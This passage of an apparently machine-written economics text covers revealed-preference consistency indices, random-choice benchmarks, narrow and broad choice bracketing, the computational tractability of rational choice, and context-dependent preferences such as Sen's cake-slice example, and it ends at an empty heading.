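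However, the Houtman–Maks index ignores the size of a violation. We would have to discard one of Maria's purchases even if the other bundle had been only a cent cheaper. The index is also hard to calculate. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that no known algorithm is guaranteed to compute it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of observations.

A different problem with the money-pump index is that each cycle has its own value. With 26 purchases there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment*, show that the mean and median over all violations are computationally hard. An average can also fall when the agent makes another, smaller mistake.

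The trader can sometimes profit even when the consumer's choices are rational. Suppose Maria buys one unit each of two goods when each costs 1 euro, and two units of each when each costs 2 euros. She could have bought the same goods for 8 euros instead of 10 by swapping the two purchases. But her choices satisfy GARP, and Polisson and Quah point out that the second purchase might be for a festive period. The index therefore counts only cycles that violate GARP. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions of the money pump, which correspond to two notions of utility maximisation.

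Echenique's strongest objection is that an agent can look more rational as her tastes become less stable. In an example with four goods and two alternating sets of tastes, the efficiency index rises from 0.42 to 0.50 as the tastes move further apart, and the money-pump index also improves. Echenique suggests fitting a separate utility function to each purchase and making these functions as similar as possible. They can be identical only if one utility function fits all the purchases.

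### Comparison with random choice

To judge Maria's index of 0.8, we need to know how someone with no preferences would score on the same budgets. Suppose a shopper spends a random share of her 5 euros on apples each week, with every share equally likely. She violates GARP only if she spends less than a third on apples in the first week and less than a third on pears in the second, which has a probability of 1/9. To score 0.8 or less, she must spend no more than a fifth on the cheaper fruit each week, which has a probability of 1/25. A random shopper would therefore score higher than Maria 24 times out of 25.

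Random choice scores much lower when there are more budgets. In a 2007 experiment with 50 budgets per person, most simulated random choosers scored below 0.90. Researchers often treat 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99 as the minimum for approximate rationality. Varian suggested 0.95, for what he admitted were sentimental reasons, but no single threshold can suit every set of budgets.

In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the power of a test by the share of random choosers who fail it. For Maria's two budgets, this share is only 1/9. *Predictive success*, a measure based on an idea of Reinhard Selten, is the share of real people who pass minus the share of random choosers who pass. If 95 per cent of shoppers passed on Maria's budgets, predictive success would be 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If 60 per cent passed a test that random choosers always fail, it would be 0.60.

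Both measures depend on what we mean by random. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, avoid choosing a distribution by shuffling the agent's own choices. They keep each budget fixed and reassign the proportions in which she combined the goods among the budgets. If she picks proportions without regard to prices, every reassignment is equally likely, so her actual score should be typical of the shuffled scores. They reject random choice only if her score is unusually high. Maria's two purchases allow only one other arrangement, in which she buys more of whichever fruit is cheaper. It scores 1, which is higher than her actual score, but two purchases are too few for a statistical test.

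Random choice can also miss differences between sets of budgets. Echenique gives two pairs of budgets that differ only in which goods have which prices, so they are equally demanding for random choosers. But a shopper with the same two sets of tastes scores about 0.2 on one pair and has no violation on the other.

### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran an online experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts along a budget line. They were paid for the points in one account from one round, both chosen at random. The average efficiency index was 0.881, compared with 0.954 for 93 Berkeley students and staff in an earlier laboratory experiment with 50 budgets.

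As with Maria's earlier bet on a coin, GARP alone doesn't rule out choosing the account that offers fewer points. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so a person who cares only about her winnings should be equally happy with the mirror image of any choice. When Choi and colleagues added the mirror images to the data, the average index fell to 0.733.

On average, older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger people, and people with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people with high incomes. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after controlling for income, education and other characteristics. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experiment measures a general ability to make good decisions.

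Supermarket records contain more violations, though mostly small ones. Echenique and colleagues followed the food purchases of 494 households in an American city for two years, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 violated GARP, and all but one of the 396 had a pair of periods that contradicted each other. The average money-pump index was about 6 per cent, or roughly 13 dollars of a 213-dollar monthly food bill.

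Some of these violations may come from errors in the price data, because the researchers used shelf prices and many shoppers had coupons. They found that errors of the size coupons would cause could explain every violation. However, their test is lenient, and it assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household in every period.

When Echenique and colleagues simulated random purchases on the same budgets, only three or four of the 494 households violated GARP, so the real households did far worse than chance. They take this as a reason to distrust random purchasing as a benchmark. A shopper who spreads her money at random over many products probably buys a similar mixture every month, so her tastes look stable. They add that irrationality, unlike rationality, can take many forms.

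Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested whether people who choose consistently in a supermarket also do so in an experiment. They had two years of meat and vegetable purchases for 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, who also made 22 investment choices in an experiment. Consistency scores from the two settings were uncorrelated on all four indices used: the efficiency, money-pump and Houtman–Maks indices, and one based on the cheapest comparisons to ignore to make the choices consistent.

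In a second experiment, 302 customers made choices about risk, food and sharing money. Their scores on the three tasks were moderately correlated. Within the supermarket, correlations between product categories and between periods were generally low. These results are evidence against a single general ability, although consistency in supermarkets also depends on seasons and promotions, which the experiments left out.

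So we can't use Maria's consistency as an investor to decide how far to trust her shopping choices as evidence of her utility function. All these studies test one kind of choice at a time, so someone could score 1 on food and 1 on investments without having a utility function that covers both. Experiments on bracketing come closer to testing whether someone has such a function.

### Splitting graded comparisons

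Sometimes an agent can say how much better one option is than another. Suppose Maria values plan a at 2 euros more than b, and b at 2 euros more than c, but a at only 1 euro more than c. Going around the loop, her differences are

a − b = 2, b − c = 2 and c − a = −1.

They should add up to 0, as in the loop test for joining local utilities measured in money, but they add up to 3.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, look for the scores whose differences come closest to the stated ones. Here we minimise

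(s_a − s_b − 2)² + (s_b − s_c − 2)² + (s_c − s_a + 1)².

When the agent has compared every pair equally often, each option's score is its average margin over all the options, including a margin of 0 over itself. Plan a scores (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1, plan b scores 0 and plan c scores −1. The consistent part of her differences is then 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and −2 for c over a, which leaves a residue of 1 on each link.

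The squares of the stated differences add up to 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The consistent part accounts for 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and the residue for 3, so a third of the total is cyclic. The squares of the two parts always add up to the total. At the best-fitting scores, the residues at each option must cancel, because otherwise raising or lowering that option's score would improve the fit. The residue therefore consists entirely of cycles.

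Maria's three comparisons still give the same ranking of a, b, c. They are inconsistent only in the size of the differences, so an observer who needs only a ranking doesn't have to repair anything.

If some pairs are missing, we find the scores by solving one linear equation per option. The residue then splits again, into a part from triangles and a part that appears only in longer loops. When three comparisons in a triangle don't add up to 0, at least one of them must be wrong. In a longer loop, suppose Maria compares four plans and finds a better than b, b better than c, c better than d, and d better than a, each by 1 euro. Any three of these comparisons are consistent, so we can't trace the inconsistency to a smaller group of them.

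Asking her to compare a and c would narrow down where the mistake is. If she says that a is worth 2 euros more than c, the triangle a, b, c is consistent and the triangle a, c, d is off by 4 euros, so the mistake is probably in one of the comparisons among a, c and d. If she has compared every pair, every longer loop can be split into triangles in this way, so all her comparisons are consistent with each other if every triangle is consistent.

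The type of conflict also affects which parts of the ranking we can trust. Jiang and colleagues suggest that when the conflicts are mostly in triangles, the order of options ranked close together is unreliable, but the order of options ranked far apart is still reliable. People might disagree about whether hamburgers rank above pizza, and whether caviar ranks above truffles, but still rank caviar and truffles above hamburgers and pizza.

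They tried the method on ratings of six films by Netflix users. When they used only which film each user rated higher, the cyclic part was 30 per cent of the total, and the largest conflicts involved the order of *Witness* and *October Sky*. With differences in stars, the cyclic part was 77 per cent. For ratios of stars they report 115 per cent, which must be an error, because the residual of a least-squares fit can't be larger than the data.

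### Choosing a repair

Dropping a comparison makes sense if mistakes are rare and the remaining comparisons are right. With only three comparisons, though, we can't tell which one to drop. If we drop Maria's comparison of a and b, the other two give the ranking b, a, c. Dropping her comparison of b and c gives a, c, b, and dropping her comparison of a and c gives a, b, c. The first two rankings each reverse a preference she stated.

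More comparisons help locate an error. With four plans, suppose five of the six comparisons agree and the sixth is off by 3. Minimising the sum of the absolute errors leaves the whole error on the sixth, while least squares leaves only 1.5 there and puts 0.75 on each of four correct comparisons. If we know only the rankings, finding the smallest set of comparisons to drop so that the rest are consistent is NP-hard, so no fast method is known for large cases.

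We can give more weight to comparisons we know are more reliable. In a single loop, each link's share of the error is inversely proportional to its weight. If Maria's comparison of a and b has a weight of 4 and the others have 1, it changes by 1/3 and each of the others changes by 4/3. A weight of 4 would be right if she had made this comparison four times with independent errors, but it would make the result worse if she had repeated the same mistake each time.

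Asking the person again assumes that the contradiction was a slip and that her tastes haven't changed since. If she gives the same contradictory answers, they probably weren't slips. We can use the residue to choose which questions to repeat, starting with the triangles whose sums are furthest from 0. This only works when the person can be questioned again, as Savage could be about his answers to Allais. An economist working from old receipts doesn't have that option.

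The most cautious repair is to accept a partial ranking. Suppose Maria prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, but prefers all three to d. We can keep the three comparisons with d and leave a, b and c unranked relative to each other. This assumes that whatever went wrong inside the loop didn't affect the comparisons outside it. The partial ranking is enough if she only has to decide whether to reject d, but not if she has to pick one of the other three.

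Whether a contradiction prevents a choice therefore depends on the decision as well as on the size of the contradiction. For the graded comparisons, least squares, the weighted version and two of the three deletions all rank plan a first, so Maria can choose a unless she has a particular reason to doubt her comparison of a and b. For the apples and pears, the second bundle ranks higher than the first if we discard the first purchase, but lower if we discard the second. We therefore can't infer from her purchases which bundle she prefers.

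## Agents who treat each problem in isolation

Someone can choose consistently within each problem and still end up with a poor combination of choices, because she ignores how the problems affect each other. An observer who studied her problems one at a time would find no contradictions, but the utility function behind her choices might be a bad guide to what is good for her overall.

### Narrow and broad bracketing

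Suppose an agent makes K choices at once, x₁ from a set B₁, x₂ from a set B₂ and so on, and only their total matters to her in the end. For example, she might buy food in two shops and eat all of it in the same week. If her utility function is u, a *broad bracketer* picks the combination that maximises

u(x₁ + … + x_K).

A *narrow bracketer* picks the x₁ in B₁ that maximises u(x₁), the x₂ in B₂ that maximises u(x₂), and so on, as if each choice were her only one.

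A narrow bracketer's choices also maximise the sum u(x₁) + … + u(x_K). So if she is consistent within each problem, a global utility function fits all her choices. But this function values each choice separately, although she only cares about the total, and it can rank combinations very differently from u(x₁ + … + x_K).

### A dominated pair of gambles

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices at the same time:

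- a sure gain of 240 dollars, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 dollars
- a sure loss of 750 dollars, or a 75 per cent chance of losing 1,000 dollars

About 85 per cent chose the sure gain and 87 per cent chose the risky loss. The table shows the two popular options combined and the two unpopular ones combined.

| Pair of options | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | gain 240 | lose 760 |
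| Risky gain and sure loss | gain 250 | lose 750 |

The unpopular pair is 10 dollars better in both cases, so nobody who prefers more money to less should choose the popular pair, yet 73 per cent of participants did. When Tversky and Kahneman added up each pair and offered the totals as a single choice, everyone took the better one.

Those amounts were hypothetical. With small real stakes, 60 per cent of Tversky and Kahneman's participants still chose the worse pair. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment in London with real payments of up to 10 pounds. Of 53 participants, 28 per cent chose the worse pair and 11 per cent chose the better one. The rest took one option from each pair. When another group saw the four possible totals instead of two separate choices, nobody chose the worst one.

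The size of the stakes seems to matter more than whether they are real. With small hypothetical amounts, 34 per cent chose the worse pair, which isn't significantly different from the 28 per cent who did so with real ones. With large hypothetical amounts, 54 per cent chose it in the laboratory and 66 per cent in a survey of Americans.

Narrow bracketing doesn't explain every bad choice in these data. In another of the survey's problems, 29 per cent of people picked a dominated total even when they saw all the totals side by side, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this.

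### Which preferences are at risk

Tversky and Kahneman's example relies on people avoiding risk when they stand to gain and seeking it when they stand to lose. But a narrow bracketer can make the same kind of mistake without ever seeking risk. Suppose Maria values a prize of x euros at √x and maximises expected utility in each problem:

- She can have 30 euros for certain, or toss a coin for 0 or 100 euros. The toss is worth the same to her as a sure 25, so she takes the 30.
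- She can have 345 euros for certain, or toss another coin for 300 or 400 euros. This toss is worth about 348 to her, so she takes it.

Together, her choices give her 330 or 430 euros with equal probability. The options she rejected would have given her 345 or 445. She gave up 20 euros, on average, to avoid a risk in the first problem, but wouldn't give up 5 euros to avoid the same risk in the second.

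Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that such a pair exists whenever adding a fixed sum to all the prizes of some gamble changes how much the agent would pay to avoid its risk. The only expected-utility maximisers for whom no such pair exists are those with *constant absolute risk aversion*, whose utility is linear or exponential in money. With the utility function −e^(−rx), for example, the expected utility of two independent gambles is minus the product of two factors, one for each gamble, so the agent's best choice in one problem does not depend on her choice in the other.

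If the gambles can be correlated, only risk-neutral narrow bracketers are sure to avoid combinations of choices that leave them worse off whatever happens. A risk-averse narrow bracketer might pay to get rid of a 100-euro bet on heads, and pay again to get rid of a 100-euro bet on tails on the same toss, although the two bets together carry no risk.

Giving some weight to the total doesn't prevent such mistakes. Rabin and Weizsäcker also consider an agent who maximises a weighted average of her utility from the total and her utilities from the separate problems. Unless she has constant absolute risk aversion, some pair of problems leads her to choose a dominated combination, however small the weight on the separate problems.

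### Testing each kind of bracketing

Tversky and Kahneman's experiment can rule out that someone is a broad bracketer, but not that she is a narrow one, because every pair of answers fits narrow bracketing for some attitude to risk. We also can't tell from the experiment how the people who avoided the worse pair made their choices.

Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed experiments that can refute either model. Participants went through five rounds, two of which had two parts. In each part they divided a budget between two goods, and the researchers added up what they had bought in both parts. One round, drawn at random, determined the payment. There were three experiments, with about 100 people in each:

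- In the *risk* experiment, the goods were assets that paid out on different rolls of a die.
- In the *social* experiment, they were payments to two anonymous people.
- In the *shopping* experiment, they were fictitious apples and oranges, which the researchers exchanged for money using a known formula.

The tests use the strong axiom of revealed preference, which forbids cycles among different choices. To test for narrow bracketing, Ellis and Freeman treat every part as a separate observation and check the axiom. To test for broad bracketing, they treat each round as one observation, in which the person chose a total from all the possible totals. They prove that the data pass each test if and only if some increasing utility function fits them under that kind of bracketing. In the risk and social experiments, they also assume that people treat the two goods symmetrically, since the die was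 fair and the recipients were anonymous.

One round of the risk experiment shows how the predictions differ. In the first part, people divided 10 tokens between an asset that paid 1 dollar per token if a die showed 1 to 3 and an asset that paid 1.20 dollars per token if it showed 4 to 6. In the second part, they divided 16 tokens between two assets that each paid 1 dollar per token, one on low numbers and the other on high numbers. The most common choice was to put 4 tokens on low numbers and 6 on high numbers in the first part, and 8 on each in the second. Together, these choices pay 12 dollars on a low roll and 15.20 dollars on a high one.

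With all 10 of the first tokens on high numbers and 12 of the other 16 on low numbers, they would have received 12 or 16 dollars, depending on the roll. A risk-averse broad bracketer would instead put 14 of the 16 on low numbers and get 14 dollars whatever the roll.

Narrow bracketing can also be tested, because a narrow bracketer must divide the tokens in the same way each time the same problem appears. The first part of this round appeared again on its own and as part of another round. In one of these comparisons, 54 of the 99 participants made exactly the same choice both times, and 76 made choices that differed by at most one token.

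Across the three experiments, 40–43 per cent of people were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16 per cent with broad bracketing, allowing for small errors. Many of the others were consistent with *partial-narrow* bracketing, in which people give some weight to the total and some to each part. But that model also permits far more behaviour. Of the roughly 63 million possible sets of choices in the risk and social experiments, it permits 35,797, compared with 6 for narrow bracketing and 12 for broad bracketing.

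Ellis and Freeman therefore score each model for each person. They allow the model enough errors to fit that person's choices, and give it a higher score if it then permits fewer sets of choices. By this measure, narrow bracketing best describes 74 per cent of people, broad bracketing 13 per cent and the intermediate models 6 per cent. Broad bracketing was least common in the risk experiment, at 2 per cent, and most common in the shopping experiment, at 27 per cent.

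Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that 89 per cent of people in their survey bracketed narrowly and 11 per cent broadly. They had to assume that everyone did one or the other and had the same attitude to risk. Ellis and Freeman find a similar share of broad bracketers without either assumption.

The shopping experiment can measure the cost of narrow bracketing because the researchers knew exactly what each bundle was worth. In one round, a narrow bracketer's best choices total 7 apples and 12 oranges, worth $14.93, while a broad bracketer can get 10 of each, worth $16. On average, the people classified as narrow bracketers earned $1.34 less per two-part round than the broad bracketers.

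It isn't clear why so many people bracket narrowly, but many do so even after seeing the whole problem. In an online version of the risk experiment, Ellis and Freeman told some participants to examine both parts before choosing, but only 2 of 200 people bracketed broadly. When the parts were on separate tabs, 28 people opened both tabs before making their final choices in both two-part rounds, and 21 of them still bracketed narrowly.

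### How to arbitrage a narrow bracketer

Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers*, prove that an observer can tell the two kinds of bracketing apart if and only if there is *price variation*, meaning that the person would pay more for some bundle in one choice than in another.

Suppose Maria works one hour a day in a library and seven in a shop. If she brackets narrowly, she thinks about each job as if it were her only work. A second hour in the library seems easy, so she would do it for 10 euros. A seventh hour in the shop is exhausting, so she would pay 18 euros to avoid it. A trader who offers her both deals at once can pay her 10 euros to work the extra library hour and charge her 18 to skip the shop hour. She still works eight hours a day but has 8 euros less, so she is worse off if the two jobs are equally tiring.

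A broad bracketer would notice that the two deals together leave her hours unchanged and would refuse to pay for them. The trader would also fail if Maria valued an hour at 12 euros however many hours she worked, since she would then reject both deals. But the observer couldn't then tell how she brackets, because her utility would be her money plus 12 euros for each free hour, which gives the same answer whether she adds up the jobs first or judges them separately.

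Ellis and Freeman also prove that when the problems involve the same goods, as Maria's two jobs do, both kinds of bracketing always lead to the same choices only if utility is linear. When each problem involves different goods, additive utility is enough, as long as the choice in one problem doesn't restrict the choices in the others.

Fallucchi and Kaufmann tried to arbitrage real participants, using three sources of price variation. The table shows how many people they could classify.

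| Source of price variation | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Different amounts of money | 50.3% | 14.6% |
| Violations of expected utility | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Violations of the weak axiom | 26.3% | 38.1% |

The first row resembles Ellis and Freeman's results, but the other two reverse them. An observer therefore can't assume that three quarters of people bracket narrowly in every kind of problem, and has to test for bracketing in the problems at hand.

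### Bracketing and the limits of computation

Broad bracketing becomes much harder as the number of problems grows. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara, 2020) gives the example of an insurer that has to accept or reject contracts from many clients. With 40 contracts, there are about a trillion combinations. A risk-neutral insurer can judge each contract separately by its expected profit, but a risk-averse one has to consider the contracts together, because one wildfire might lead to claims on many of them at once.

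Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks which expected-utility maximisers could make their choices in a reasonable time. Choices are *tractable* if a computer could make them in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the options' description. This is a weak requirement, since a computer can presumably work out quickly anything that a person can.

The first theorem covers agents with symmetric preferences, who don't care which of their choices a given outcome comes from. If such an agent maximises expected utility and her choices are tractable, her utility function must be additive, so she behaves like a narrow bracketer. If she also cares only about her total income, she must be risk-neutral.

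A simple case shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose an agent gives yes-or-no answers to many questions, and then one of many equally likely scenarios occurs. In each scenario only two of her answers matter, and each pays 1 euro if it is right. She needs only 1 euro, so her utility is min{total, 1}, and her expected utility is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the two answers is right. Maximising this share is MAX-2-SAT, a well-known NP-hard problem. If her utility function were additive, she could treat each question separately and give the answer that is right in more scenarios. Camara proves that every symmetric utility function that isn't additive leads to an NP-hard problem.

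Without symmetry, some interactions are manageable. In Camara's example, whether someone needs sunscreen or a winter coat depends on where she lives. She can work out the best purchases for each location separately, and then choose the location. Camara draws a graph with a link between every two choices that interact, and measures how entangled it is by its *Hadwiger number*. This is the size of the largest group of mutually linked points that we can get by deleting parts of the graph and merging linked points. It is 2 in this example, but if all n choices interact, it is n. A utility function is *Hadwiger separable* if such interactions are limited.

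The results rest on different assumptions:

| Camara's result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, tractable and symmetric choices require an additive utility | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Without symmetry, they require a Hadwiger-separable utility | Non-uniform Exponential Time Hypothesis | False |
| If utility is Hadwiger separable, the best choices are tractable | None | Doubtful as stated |
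| For many goals, rational and tractable choices can't guarantee any fixed share of the best result | NP is not contained in P/poly | Open |

P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check aren't quick to solve. The stronger assumption in the last row is that this remains true even if the computer gets a short piece of advice for each problem size.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), slightly less than exponential. The non-uniform version of the hypothesis is also false, because it covered algorithms that receive advice, and an algorithm can always ignore advice. Camara's second result therefore relies on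 a false assumption. Its conclusion might still be true, but it needs a new proof.

The third result seems too strong if the Hadwiger number is the measure. If an agent's choices form a flat grid and each interacts only with its neighbours, the Hadwiger number is at most 4, however large the grid. But such a grid can encode the NP-hard problem of finding the lowest-energy state of a sheet of magnets in a magnetic field.

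The first result still holds if P ≠ NP, but it concerns agents who must find the exact optimum however many choices they face. It can't explain why people failed to compare four combinations in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. At most, it suggests why narrow bracketing might be a useful habit for people who make thousands of decisions.

The last result shows that a sensible agent may not look consistent. Suppose someone needs 1 euro, and there are 100 equally likely scenarios. She makes 100 choices, and in choice i she can have 1.10 euros in scenario 1 or 1 euro in scenario i. A narrow bracketer who prefers more money always takes the 1.10, so she ends up with 110 euros in scenario 1 and nothing in any other. If she instead went through the choices in order, each time taking the option that most improved what she already had, she would end up with at least 1 euro in every scenario.

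Camara shows that a similar step-by-step method always gives an insurer with logarithmic utility at least half of the highest possible expected utility. Yet the resulting choices violate the expected-utility axioms, so an observer who tested them against those axioms might conclude that the insurer was irrational.

### What the observer recovers

An observer who misjudges how someone brackets can completely misread her tastes. In one part of Ellis and Freeman's social experiment, people divided 16 dollars between two strangers. All the broad bracketers gave 14 dollars to the first stranger and 2 to the second. In the other part of the same round, they gave nothing to the first and 12 dollars to the second, so each stranger received 14 dollars in total. An observer who looked at the 16-dollar division alone might conclude that they don't care about equality. The narrow bracketers divided the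 16 dollars almost equally, which left the totals unequal.

Once the observer knows that an agent brackets narrowly, the agent's choices in each problem reveal her utility function for single problems. If all the problems involve the same goods, the observer can apply this function to the totals and calculate how much the agent lost by bracketing narrowly. This assumes that the agent would judge a total just as she judges a single choice. When each problem involves different goods, the observer can't do this, because the agent's choices in one problem don't reveal how its goods interact with those in the others.

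Vorjohann (2023), in *Reference-dependent choice bracketing*, shows what the observer finds instead. In this model, a narrow bracketer judges each group of outcomes by her true utility function, but holds everything outside the group at a reference point, such as what she is used to. She then adds up the results. With two groups, a true utility function U(x, y) and a reference point (a, b), she maximises

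U(x, b) + U(a, y).

This sum is additive even if U isn't. It covers both groups, so she can also use it to divide a shared budget between them, although she may divide it badly.

Suppose Maria's true utility function is V from the first section, which adds the interaction term (f − 120)(s − 80) to the additive function U. Her reference point is her usual plan, where f = 120 and s = 80. If she varies only one amount from that plan, the interaction term stays zero, so her three local functions add up to exactly U.

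When a rent rise cuts her savings to 60 euros, she therefore keeps spending 120 euros on food, as U predicts. But V is −400 under this plan and would be −300 if she spent 110 euros on food. The observer predicts her behaviour correctly but is wrong about which plan is better for her. Observing more choices from the same reference point wouldn't correct the mistake, because U fits all of them.

The interaction could show up if her reference point changed. Once she was used to saving 60 euros, her local function for food would be −(f − 120)² − 20(f − 120), plus a constant, and she would cut her food budget to 110. If her true utility had been additive, getting used to lower savings wouldn't have affected what she spent on food, and U would have ranked every combination correctly.

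## When preferences change with the problem

In the last example, Maria's reference point affected what she chose, but her true utility function stayed the same. If an agent's ranking of two options instead depends on what else is on the menu, what she already has or what she decided before, no utility function on the options alone can fit all her choices. This is why Tohmé and colleagues treated context as an obstacle to gluing.

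### The guest and the mug

A guest has learned never to take the largest slice of cake. When the plate holds a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. Her preference between the small and medium slices has reversed, although both were available each time.

The example comes from Amartya Sen, who argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. Anyone who knows the guest's rule can see that she is following it perfectly.

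Other reversals are harder to justify. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money. Others received the mug and then said whether they would sell it for each of the same amounts. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. At $5, the typical chooser would take the money and the typical seller would keep the mug. Each student saw only one version, but the researchers assigned them at random, so it is unlikely that one group liked mugs more.

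Preference reversals caused by the set of options can be small outside the laboratory. In the *attraction effect*, adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* finds this effect in 3.6 million British wine purchases, but the effect changed preferences by only about 1 per cent. *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) questions whether the effect matters in practice, because it depends on comparisons that are easier to make with stylised numbers than with, say, photographs. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, found the effect reliably in their experiment, but its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics.

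### Redescribing the options

We can remove the guest's contradiction by treating "a medium slice" and "a medium slice that is the largest on the plate" as different options. We number the slices from smallest to largest and set each slice's utility to its number, minus 10 if it is the largest available. From slices 1 and 2 she takes slice 1, because slice 2 is worth only −8. From slices 1, 2 and 3 she takes slice 2. The same approach works for the mug if we value keeping a mug at $7.12 and getting one at $3.12.

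Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, turn this into a general method by specifying, for each option, which differences between menus matter. The method reduces to the ordinary theory if no differences matter, and allows a utility function to fit any behaviour if they all do.

In Maria's cycle, for example, she chooses plan a over b, b over c, and c over a. We can relabel her options as "a when the alternative is b", "b when the alternative is a", and so on, then give every option she chose a utility of 1 and every option she rejected a utility of 0. This always works, because no relabelled option appears on two menus. But we can't use these utilities to predict what she would choose from all three plans, because "a when the alternatives are b and c" is a new option.

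Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore count only differences that matter to the agent's own criterion. For the guest, all that matters is whether a slice is the largest on the plate, which makes her rule testable. If she took slice 2 from slices 1, 2 and 3, but slice 1 from slices 1, 2 and 4, she would contradict herself even after the redescription, because neither slice 1 nor slice 2 is the largest on either plate. The method doesn't refute Sen, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues agree with him that we need to know an agent's motives before we can judge her consistency.

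Sometimes the menu matters because it carries information. In an example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer orders fish when the menu offers only steak and fish. When the waiter adds that frog's legs and snails are available, the customer orders steak instead, because only good restaurants serve those dishes and he trusts only a good restaurant with steak. We can redescribe "steak" as a gamble on its quality. We can test this explanation by giving him a trustworthy review that praises the restaurant, which should also lead him to order steak.

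Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the options as they are but exclude those that a norm forbids from the choice. The guest then takes the largest slice the norm allows. However, they place almost no restrictions on what the norm can forbid. If we invented a norm after seeing the choices, we could forbid everything the agent rejected and again explain any behaviour.

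Their approach also assumes that the agent never breaks the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango from a bowl, although he would leave the last pear. A utility function with a finite penalty for rudeness can allow for this.

It is also possible to test for a norm without knowing it in advance. Xu (2007), in *Norm-Constrained Choices*, gives conditions under which choices reveal both a ranking and a rule against taking the top option. For example, if someone takes x over y and x over z, she must not take x when all three are available. The guest passes, since she takes the small slice from either pair but not from all three. An ordinary utility maximiser fails. (Xu's version of the guest takes nothing if there is only one slice. Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*,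 characterise a similar rule that allows her to take a largest slice if another is equally large.)

Reference points can be harder to observe than menus, because in some theories they are the agent's own expectations. Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, shows that one such theory can be tested without observing those expectations. The theory is equivalent to three axioms that together weaken the weak axiom of revealed preference.

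### Using several rankings

We could instead keep the original options and give the agent more than one ranking. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) suppose we know which option an agent picks from every possible menu. A set of rankings explains her choices if each option she picks is the best on its menu in at least one of them. They prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options.

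For the proof, let b be any option that she doesn't pick from the full set. For every other option a, take a ranking with a first and b second. If she picks a from some menu, the ranking that starts with a explains her choice. If she picks b, the menu can't be the full set, so it lacks some option x. The ranking that starts with x then explains her choice, because b is the best option on the menu.

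With three slices of cake, the guest takes the medium slice from the full set, so we can let b be the small one. This gives two rankings:

- medium, small, large
- large, small, medium

The first ranking explains why the guest takes the medium slice when all three are available, and the second explains why she takes the small slice over the medium one. But the second ranking puts the large slice first, which is a strange way to describe modesty. Kalai and colleagues accept that if we know the guest is worried about looking greedy, we should redescribe her options instead.

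An explanation with few rankings is still informative, because most patterns of choice can't be explained that way. As the number of options, N, grows, the share of patterns that can be explained with fewer than N − 1 rankings goes to zero. Always taking the second-largest slice needs only log₂N rankings, rounded up, which is 3 for eight slices and 10 for a thousand.

However, some simple rules take many rankings to explain. Suppose a voter always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale. With 10,000 possible candidates, we would need more than 9,400 rankings to explain the voter's choices.

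An agent with two motives does not always need two rankings either. Suppose Maria buys the most ethical coffee on the shelf, unless it costs more than 6 euros, in which case she ignores ethics and buys the cheapest. If the coffees cost 3, 5 and 9 euros, and the more expensive ones are more ethical, she buys the 5-euro coffee when only the first two are available and the 3-euro coffee when all three are. No single ranking gives both choices, so she needs two. But if she ignored ethics only when no coffee on the shelf was ethical enough, one ranking would be enough. It would list the sufficiently ethical coffees first, from most to least ethical, and then the rest from cheapest to most expensive.

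To predict what an agent will choose from a new menu, we also need to know which ranking she will use. Luce and Raiffa's customer has one ranking for menus with frog's legs and another for menus without them. We could combine these into a single utility function that depends on both the dish and whether frog's legs are on the menu, but this amounts to redescribing the options.

### Keeping the comparisons that never reverse

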